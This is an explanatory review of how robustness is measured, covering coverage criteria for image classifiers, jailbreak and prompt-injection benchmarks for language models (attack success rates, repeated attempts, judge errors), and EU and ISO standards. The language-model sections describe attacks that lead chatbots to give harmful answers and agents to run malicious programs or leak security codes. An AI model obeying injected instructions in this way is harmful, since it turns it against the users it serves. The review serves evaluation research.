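The retraining may have been too weak to reveal a benefit. Adversarial training makes new adversarial examples as the network changes, but Dong and colleagues used fixed sets made for the original network. A network can learn to handle those examples and remain just as vulnerable to new ones. If none of the retrained networks became much more robust, the measured changes in robustness were mostly noise, so nothing could have correlated strongly with them.

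The coverage figures are also a problem because the main comparison used the same test images for every network on a given dataset, so differences in coverage came from the networks, not from more thorough testing. The retraining experiment is closer to what researchers had hoped for, but it is the one that depends on the fixed sets.

### What measurement error does to a correlation

Random error in a score weakens its correlation with anything else. Suppose the true robustness of a group of networks has a variance of 4, and the score adds random error with a variance of 6. The measured scores then have a variance of 10, and the score's reliability, which is the share of that variance that reflects real differences, is 40%.

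The error is unrelated to coverage, so it adds nothing to the covariance between coverage and robustness. But it raises the standard deviation of the scores from 2 to √10, or about 3.16, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The correlation therefore shrinks by a factor of 2/3.16, which is the square root of 0.4:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

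A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38. If the coverage figures also contained random error, the 0.38 would have to be multiplied by the square root of their reliability.

This formula holds for Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. Kendall's correlation has no equally general formula, but for normally distributed data the same example would lower it from 0.41 to 0.25. In a study of 44 independent networks, a correlation of 0.25 would fail to reach statistical significance about a third of the time. Dong and colleagues had 44 networks for CIFAR-10, but these were four versions of each of 11 original networks, so they provided less information than 44 independent networks would.

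Random error could have hidden a real link between coverage and robustness. But it is a poor explanation for the negative correlations with CLEVER, because it pulls correlations towards zero rather than systematically reversing them.

Systematic error in robustness scores can reverse a correlation. Suppose four networks have coverage of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% and true robust accuracies of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so coverage and robustness have a perfect positive correlation. If the test overstates the accuracies by 60, 40, 20 and 0 points, the scores are 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, and the correlation becomes perfectly negative. This could happen if a network's architecture affects both its coverage and the error in its robustness score.

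Researchers can estimate the random part of the error by computing CLEVER twice on separate sets of images and correlating the two sets of scores. Both runs would share any systematic error, so detecting it requires a different way of measuring robustness.

### The same question with attacks

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) used attacks to measure the robustness of eight networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They added 2,500 adversarial examples to the training images in ten steps, each time choosing the examples that raised coverage most. Coverage rose, but none of the attack-based measures improved steadily, and most correlations were weak.

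They also compared two kinds of retraining. One used images from coverage-guided tools, which change a picture's brightness, blur it, rotate it or cover parts of it. The other was adversarial training with PGD. The table shows the accuracy of three of the eight networks.

| Network | Retrained with | Unchanged images | Coverage-guided images | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Coverage-guided images | 98.7% | 91.0% | 0% |
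| LeNet-5, MNIST | PGD | 97.0% | 90.1% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided images | 75.4% | 60.5% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.7% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| Small network, SVHN | Coverage-guided images | 94.3% | 84.5% | 1.1% |
| Small network, SVHN | PGD | 87.7% | 74.1% | 50.6% |

Coverage-guided retraining leaves these networks with almost no accuracy under PGD, but someone who tested them only on coverage-guided images would conclude that it works better. The near-zero accuracy under PGD is stronger evidence of weakness than a low CLEVER score, because each successful attack proves that the network fails on that input.

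Yan and colleagues also tested the idea behind coverage directly by changing the attack so that its images would raise coverage as little as possible. The attack still succeeded almost every time. Adversarial examples are therefore easy to find even among images that activate no new units, whereas a bug in a program can only cause a failure when its line runs.

### Do tests with higher coverage find more mistakes?

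Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, evaluated test sets rather than networks. They generated 2,095 sets of 100 images with two attacks. To raise coverage, they added a term to each attack that rewarded spreading activity evenly across a layer's units. They then correlated each set's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network. Of the 64 correlations, across eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative.

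Some of the negative results may come from the study's design. Optimizing an attack for coverage as well as mistakes can make it less effective at causing mistakes, and average success fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its largest weight. The correlations also varied widely. Five of ResNet-56's eight tests had correlations between 0.52 and 0.59, while one of DenseNet-121's had a correlation of −0.83. The study gives good evidence that coverage is an unreliable testing goal, but weaker evidence that coverage itself does harm.

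It also shows how a test can raise coverage without becoming more thorough. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered equal numbers of images of all ten digits to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as 8s, because even unaltered 8s activate more of its units than other digits do.

Other work supports this. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of test sets with the number of faults they reveal. Significant positive correlations were rare across 210 combinations of network, coverage measure and test size, and no measure showed them consistently. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the earlier tools found mistakes because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they raised coverage.

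Dong and colleagues' main conclusion therefore does not depend on CLEVER or the Lipschitz constant. Other measures, with quite different weaknesses, also give no evidence that raising coverage makes networks robust. The weak negative correlation with CLEVER has much less support and may well be an artifact of the measurement.

Newer coverage measures face the same difficulty. Neural Coverage, proposed in 2023, measures how the units in a layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that adding a test can lower this measure and that reordering the tests can change it. It also questions the ranking of test sets that the measure's inventors treated as correct when evaluating it.

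### Choosing tests by the loss

Two of Dong's co-authors, Jingyi Wang and Jun Sun, later took a different approach. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, criticize CLEVER as extremely costly and define robustness as accuracy under a named attack, either FGSM or PGD. They also replace coverage with a measure of how close an altered image is to the highest loss that the budget allows. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an original image x₀ and an altered image x, it is

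ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x − x₀) · g

where g is the gradient of the loss at x. This is how much further the loss could rise if the gradient stayed the same. With ε = 0.1 and g = (2, −1), it is 0.3 for an unaltered image. It is zero once the attack has changed the image by (0.1, −0.1), because no allowed change could then raise the loss further along that gradient.

Wang and colleagues report a 67.02% increase in robustness, and 50.65% more improvement than DeepGini, which chooses test images by the network's output probabilities. Their definition of robustness is much easier to interpret than a Lipschitz constant. But the measure that selects the training images and the attacks that score the result both follow the gradient of the loss, so they are bound to agree to some extent. If retraining masked the gradient, both could be wrong.

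The correlation also depends on which images are tested. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, chose images by how uncertain the network was about them. Their uncertainty measures had a correlation of about 0.4 with misclassification on real images and about 0.6 when they added adversarial ones. A study could therefore report a stronger correlation by including more adversarial images.

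### Ten hazards in thirty papers

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, examined how common such problems are. They listed ten hazards and checked for them in 30 papers published in leading software engineering venues between 2018 and 2022. Every paper failed to address at least three of the hazards adequately.

- 22 papers evaluated robustness only on networks with no defence. Six others had appeared before robust networks were publicly available.
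- 16 relied on unsuitable metrics, such as the number of mistakes found. A tester can inflate that number by making many near-copies of one mistake.
- None used the strongest available attacks to evaluate its method.
- Nine retrained their networks, and seven of these tested the result on the same original images they had used to make the new training data.

To see how much the hazards matter, Ghamizi and colleagues further trained six CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples. In some versions, they used a testing metric to select the images from which they made these examples. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 8/255 for a network that began with no defence.

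| How the training images were chosen | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 68.9% | 85.0% | 36.6% |
| AutoAugment (altered copies) | 82.1% | 82.3% | 33.1% |
| Neuron coverage | 67.9% | 68.8% | 23.8% |
| DeepGini | 62.9% | 64.3% | 20.1% |

Under FGSM, choosing images by coverage looks almost as good as no selection, but under AutoAttack it is 12.8 points worse. AutoAugment's wide lead under FGSM disappears under AutoAttack. Without selection, FGSM also does more damage than PGD even though it takes only one step, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

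Coverage did worse than no selection under AutoAttack on all six networks, by 1.0 to 12.8 points. Part of the gap may be because the selected images replaced half of the original training set. The loss-based measure from *RobOT* also did worse on all six. On two of them, accuracy on unchanged images fell to about 10%, which suggests that training had failed. Ghamizi and colleagues tested the measure without the rest of the *RobOT* method, so these results do not show that the full method fails.

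Testing a network on the images used to create its extra training data can reverse a conclusion. One network's robust accuracy was 59.5% before coverage-guided training. Afterward, it fell 9.1 points to 50.4% on separate test images, but appeared to rise 3.2 points to 62.7% when the test reused the original images.

Changing the coverage threshold can even reverse the result. For another network, the researchers divided 1,000 attacked images into 40 groups and correlated each group's coverage with the network's accuracy on it. If coverage is a useful measure, groups with higher coverage should contain more mistakes, so the correlation should be negative. It was −0.69 at a threshold of 0.25 and +0.79 at 0.5.

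These examples show how large the errors can be but not their usual size, because Ghamizi and colleagues set out to find at least one case in which each hazard changed a conclusion. They advise other researchers to measure robustness with strong attacks such as AutoAttack and, if possible, with "certifiable methods". One of their two examples of such methods is CLEVER, which estimates robustness but does not certify it.

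## Can the same measures be carried over to language models?

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers train chatbots built on these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the chatbot to comply. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or email so that the model follows it instead of the user's. Researchers summarize resistance to both as a percentage, as they do for image classifiers, but they lack most of what makes robust accuracy well defined for those classifiers.

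### What gets lost

Tests of image classifiers use a norm to limit the attacker's changes and a stored label to identify errors. A norm doesn't work for a chatbot because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A stored label doesn't work either, because a request has too many acceptable and harmful answers to list, so someone has to read each answer and decide whether it is harmful. Since tests produce thousands of answers, researchers usually leave this decision to another language model, called a judge.

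In their ICML paper *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones. Image attacks need a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, because the right answer depends on the image, and replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever the input, so researchers usually let the attacker type anything. But then a request to repeat a harmful text also counts as an attack, although its success reveals no new weakness.

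The problems are harder to solve for language models because text changes in discrete steps, which makes gradients much less useful, and because skilled people still find worse failures than automatic attacks do. Defenders cannot prove a model safe when nobody has defined safety formally. Evaluation is harder partly because companies update their models without notice, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system. Testers also have to measure usefulness, since a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

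Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They add that a standard warning sign of a flawed image test, an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget, does not work for language models. Automatic attacks on these models often fail even without limits, so such a failure is little help in judging whether the test was sound.

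### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). For n harmful requests with up to K attempts at each, it is

ASR = (1/n) · Σ 1[ the judge flags at least one of the answers to request i ]

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because the rate is the share of requests that succeed at least once, not the share of attempts that succeed. If a tester tries three requests ten times each and one of the 30 attempts succeeds, the ASR is 33%, because one of the three requests succeeded.

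Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities validly. Developers' published figures often do not meet the first condition. According to a VentureBeat table of models from spring 2026, Anthropic reported prompt injection results for four kinds of use, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for one kind of use, and Google reported no results.

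The choice of requests can undermine the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models complied with them 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high ASR on such requests may show only that the model answers reasonable questions.

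### One try or a hundred

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may bring a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a p = 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1% for one try and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for 100 tries, even though the model and the attack are the same.

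Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang's team gave its own method more tries than a rival. The team reported success rates of 89% for its method and 31% for the rival, but the 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% came from a single answer. With a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%.

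They also sent another study's 160 requests, unaltered, to a Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each. With the chatbot's word choice set to be highly random, the judge flagged at least one answer to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the other study had scored 88% on the same chatbot with about as many attempts, though with a different judge. Researchers therefore need to compare an attack with repeating the unaltered requests before they can credit the attack for its success.

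Temperature, the setting that controls the amount of randomness, also matters. In a related experiment by the same researchers, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

The formula also assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. If one request in ten has a 10% chance per try and the rest have none, the average chance is 1% per try, but the ASR after 100 tries would be about 10%, not the 63% given by the formula. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found such differences between tasks when it tested an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (CAISI, 2025) reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose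 from 57% on one try to 80% within 25 tries. If every task had had an independent 57% chance on each try, the rate would have reached almost 100%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of requests that survive N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is estimated from the data. If 40% survive 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% (0.4 × 10^(−0.4)) would survive 1,000. If all requests had the same chance of surviving each try, almost none would survive 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 tries from data on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

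Feng and colleagues also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini performed worse than another with one try but better with 15. The number of attempts works like a perturbation budget, since a ranking at one value may not hold at another.

Anthropic published results at two values in July 2026, from a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives these success rates:

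| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

With equal numbers of attempts, attacks on Sol succeeded about four to six times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. Someone who compared Sol's attack success rate for one attempt with Opus 4.8's rate for 15 would wrongly conclude that Sol was harder to attack.

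### How wrong are the judges?

Suppose a judge flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and a share FPR of the harmless ones. If a single attempt truly succeeds with probability α, the measured rate will average

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

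Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a test that makes 100 independent tries per request would count 63% of requests as successful attacks on a model that never gave a harmful answer. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, a jailbreak test can therefore understate robustness as well as overstate it.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests and three judging methods. One method, keyword matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another uses a trained classifier, and the third uses the language model Qwen3 to rate how specific and convincing an answer is. The table shows average success rates for four of the attacks.

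| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| B | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| C | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| D | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The order under Qwen3 is the exact reverse of the order under keyword matching, and attack A drops from first of all eight to last. The researchers read 50 of the answers attack A drew from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request. The classifier gives A a much higher rate than Qwen3 does and C a much lower one, so it is not simply stricter or more lenient. Disagreement alone does not show which judge is right, and Nguyen and colleagues did not have independent labels for each answer.

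In a separate test, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unaltered, 100 times each. The success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the rate at about 42%, though without formal criteria.

Schwinn and other researchers collected human labels on a larger scale for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They attacked four models with five methods and kept 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average.

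The near-chance result applies only to answers the first judge flagged. That judge had already removed the answers it labeled safe, including most plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify. Judges are therefore not necessarily near chance on everything a chatbot writes, but the flagged answers are the ones counted as successes in an ASR.

The errors also affected rankings. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. For example, a reported rate of 90% with a precision of 20% becomes 18%. This correction is rough because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have at least one harmful answer than a request with only one, and because it does not count harmful answers the judge missed. Combining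 several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives some evidence that model rankings can survive judge error. It randomly changed the judge's decisions in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreement and at higher rates. The resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original. Random errors affect all models in much the same way and partly cancel out. The simulations do not cover a judge that consistently misreads one model's style, the error that produced the false difference between 46% and 60%.

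A defence can also exploit the judge's errors without anyone intending it. Rando and colleagues note that a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge will remove the answers the judge would have flagged. It may then score almost perfectly while still letting through harmful answers that both models miss.

### When no attack succeeds

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios that matter, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce zero successes about 5% of the time.

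Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no failures favours a safer model over one that fails twice as often. With 520 prompts, such a result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore give good evidence about frequent harms but almost none about rare ones.

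The choice of attack matters as much as the number of prompts. If an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A tester who began with even odds would then put the probability of safety at 90%. If the attack would succeed against 90% of both, a failure would not change the odds, so a high success rate alone does not make an attack a good test.

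A test that finds no failures also covers only the attacks that someone tried. As with image classifiers, defences that did well on fixed tests have often failed against adaptive attacks. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Measuring only whether a model can be broken would not have distinguished between them.

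### Simpler tests or concrete harms?

Schwinn and colleagues propose splitting the problem into parts that researchers can measure. A test could cover one narrow behaviour, such as using slurs, which software can detect more reliably than harm in general. Researchers would also report different harms separately. Some benchmarks include copyright in an overall robustness score, but some developers never trained their models to refuse requests for copyrighted material, so a low score for those models partly reflects a design choice.

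Another proposal needs no judge. Researchers would train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger, then test whether an attack can extract the key. Success is easy to check, and because the researchers know a working input exists, a failed search shows a weakness in the attack. Schwinn and colleagues also want shared leaderboards, and they want companies to keep model versions available and unchanged for a guaranteed period.

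They acknowledge that simple tests may not reflect real threats. Image defences that resisted small pixel changes could still fail against a change of colour, and people have found chatbot weaknesses that automatic attacks missed. Rando and colleagues raise a related objection to their own position. Pixel distances were always a simplified stand-in for security, so the new problems may look harder because researchers have finally started to study the real ones. On this view, a rough measure of actual harm has better construct validity than an exact measure of something few attackers care about.

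Prompt injection offers the best support for this view, because the harm can be a specific event. CAISI's tests checked whether the agent ran a malicious program or sent a security code to a stranger, so no judge had to interpret an answer. CAISI also recommends looking at each task separately, because the 57% average counts a harmless email to a stranger the same as running a malicious program.

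Even with concrete tasks, evaluators must still decide how many attempts to allow and whether the attacks were strong enough, so a company could still report a reassuring figure from a weak test. Rando and colleagues suggest judging research by its purpose. Showing that an attack causes clear and immediate harm is useful even if nobody can quantify the harm, but tracking scientific progress requires narrow, formal problems like the pixel budgets. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's email would learn more from how often the agent leaks security codes, provided the test allowed as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

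## What do standards and laws ask for without an agreed metric?

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to be robust but doesn't specify how robust, and the European standard that should supply the details is unfinished. International standards offer guidance, but they let the company being assessed make most of the choices that determine a system's robustness score.

### The EU AI Act

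The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include some of those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. *Article 15* requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It specifies no number, metric or test, but requires the European Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" with bodies such as measurement and benchmarking authorities.

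Article 15 also divides the subject differently from most researchers. It defines robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a company may achieve partly through backup systems. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, and the Act requires measures against them "where appropriate". The paragraph on benchmarks mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" but not cybersecurity, so it does not clearly cover accuracy under attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses these provisions to help narrow the gap between legal terms and machine learning research.

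Article 15 requires companies to state their system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It sets no such requirement for robustness, but the Act's annex on technical documentation requires companies to record the metrics they used to measure robustness.

None of this applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament wanted the necessary standards to be in place first.

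### The missing European standard

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write those standards, which are called harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each one against the Act and, if it fits, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

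CEN and CENELEC have already published a standard on quality management for the Act, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The work on robustness is much further behind. Robustness was originally combined with accuracy in a draft numbered 18229-2. *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), a listing by Serbia's standards institute, ISS, shows a comment period on that draft closing in January 2026. The committee then appears to have split the draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists part 2 as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by the German standards body, shows robustness as a separate part 5 that began on 4 August 2026 and has no draft yet. It gives the same starting date for a separate part on accuracy.

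The standard that covers adversarial examples, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity, is further along. A different working group is writing it, and it went to national members for comment in May 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* listing, it will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure adequately achieves a given security goal. Separate standards for attacks and ordinary faults make some sense, since networks that resist one often do poorly on the other.

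Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a non-binding guide meant to help companies until the harmonised standards arrive. Among the technical references still in development, the guide emphasizes the old combined draft. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

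### What ISO/IEC 24029 prescribes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have their own series of standards on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Following it does not by itself give a company the presumption of conformity.

Part 1, a technical report by ISO (2021), sorts the available methods into three families:

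- Statistical methods measure performance on a set of data and compare it with a threshold. Accuracy under attack belongs here.
- Formal methods prove that a property holds for a whole range of inputs, as verifiers do.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, for example in field trials.

ISO says that each method covers only some aspects of robustness, so an assessment has to combine several. It calls the evaluation "case-specific" because organizations need different goals and metrics. It also describes the subject as an open area of research.

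Part 1 also describes a typical procedure, in which a tester chooses the goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the tester goes back to an earlier step and may add goals or modify the metrics. This is reasonable when the original test was badly designed, but it also lets a company respond to a failed test by looking for a metric on which its network passes.

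Part 2, by ISO (2023), covers formal methods. Its main example of a robustness property is stability, meaning that the network's output stays the same while the input varies within a specified range. A user can ask whether the variation stays below a threshold, which corresponds to testing at a fixed budget, or how large the stable range is, which corresponds to measuring the minimal perturbation. In one example, the network must still classify a car image as a car under every rotation of up to five degrees, and the user has to decide whether five degrees is enough.

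Part 3 covers statistical methods. Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO still lists it as under development. The draft (ISO, 2025) is stricter than part 1 in requiring users to set their thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. They must also use representative data and keep testing the network after deployment.

The draft recommends a further test when a company moves a network to different hardware or software. Such a test would have caught the tampered network that failed in lower-precision arithmetic.

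The draft contains very little about attacks. Its two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness defines the measure as the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation" and lists FGSM and PGD among the methods that testers can use. It does not specify a norm, budget or number of steps, or require testers to adapt the attack to the defence. A company could therefore use FGSM alone, which can make a network look much more robust than AutoAttack would.

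The draft is more careful about scores like CLEVER, which use extreme value theory to estimate how steep a network is. It recommends using them only to compare networks, not as absolute measures of robustness. But gradient masking can distort these comparisons too.

Another method in the draft compares a network's performance under normal and unusual conditions. The network counts as robust if the drop is below the threshold. A network that gives the same answer to every input can easily pass this test because its performance need not drop at all, so the result means little without the network's clean accuracy.

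### Two reports on one medical classifier

Suppose a company sells a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network would have to meet the high-risk requirements by 2 August 2028, the deadline that Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives for AI in medical devices. Team-NB, an association of the organizations that assess medical devices before sale, confirms that these requirements will apply directly. That could change, because a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt such devices, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains.

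The company has to document robustness and asks two teams to do so independently, using the draft of part 3. The table shows choices they could make.

| Choice | What the draft requires | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Nothing specific | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Budget | A fixed maximum | The smallest step on the 0–255 scale | The largest change that radiologists overlook |
| Attack | Nothing specific; FGSM and PGD are examples | FGSM | PGD with 200 steps, adapted to the network |
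| Data | Representative of the intended use | One hospital that expects to use the network | Five hospitals with different scanners |
| Statistic | A metric suited to the task | Overall accuracy | Share of pneumonia cases detected |
| Threshold | Set in advance and justified | A drop of at most 10 points | A drop of at most 10 points |

The choice of statistic alone could decide whether the network passes. Suppose the teams used the same attack on the same 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. Before the attack, the network is right on 870 of the 900 healthy X-rays and 90 of the 100 pneumonia cases, an accuracy of 96%. Under attack, it is right on 860 healthy X-rays and 40 pneumonia cases, an accuracy of 90%. The team that reports accuracy finds a drop of 6 points and passes the network. The team that reports the share of pneumonia cases detected finds a drop of 50 points, from 90% to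 40%, and fails it.

An assessor might well reject overall accuracy as unsuited to a task where missed cases matter so much. The other choices are harder to challenge. Each hospital's X-rays represent some intended use, yet in the chest X-ray study the same network's accuracy under attack varied widely between collections. FGSM, the first team's choice, is a weak attack by the standards of current research, but it is listed in the draft as a method.

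The problem is worse for a buyer who compares two products. If one company submits a report like the first and its rival submits one like the second, the first product will probably look more robust, even if it is less so. Neither report would let the buyer convert one result into the other.

### The case for leaving the choices open

No single norm or budget would suit every product the law covers. ISO's examples in part 2 include medical scans, which vary with the patient's position and the lighting in the room, and self-driving cars, which must work in different weather and pollution. The draft of part 3 adds electrical interference in heart recordings and unfamiliar accents in speech. A pixel budget of 8/255 would be meaningless for heart recordings and speech, and would miss most of what matters for scans and driving. The acceptable failure rate also differs, because a missed pneumonia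 does more harm than a mislabelled holiday photograph.

Detailed rules also go out of date. A law written in 2018 might have prescribed a version of PGD that later attacks easily outperformed, and companies would have had good reason to train their networks for that test. Article 15's vague wording lets the expected methods improve without a new law.

These arguments apply much better to the choice of which changes a network should withstand, which depends on its use, than to the choice of attack. Once a company claims that its network withstands ℓ∞ changes of 1/255, the true robust accuracy on a given set of images has a definite value, and a weak attack estimates it badly. A standard could leave the norm, budget and data to the company and still set a minimum strength for the attack, require an adaptive attack where the network has a special defence, and make the company publish results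 at several budgets. Researchers have had a checklist of this kind since 2019. Such a standard would need regular updates, as does one that names FGSM.

### Does NIST's proof rule out a fixed test?

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial ...". Guardrails are the rules and filters that decide which requests an AI system refuses. The proof seems to give mathematical support to the case against fixed rules.

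The proof, by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It assumes a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts and a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument then has four steps:

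1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some blocked prompt. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a pair, and output the prompt.
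4. That search program would be short, because only the number n in it grows, and n takes up about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits. A program far shorter than a million bits would then output the prompt, which contradicts the statement.

So there are true statements about blocked prompts that the checker can never verify, but they concern the length of the programs that could produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow. For example, a policy might block every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a simple word search enforces the policy perfectly. The third step assumes that a program can list the blocked prompts.

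A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. It assumes there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts. One branch of its proof covers the case where the statement in step 1 is false, and counts the checker's failure to verify that statement as support for the theorem, even though a checker should not verify false statements.

Neither version applies to fixed test suites, which are collections of test cases, not filters. The proof also does not limit what verifiers can establish about image classifiers within a pixel budget.

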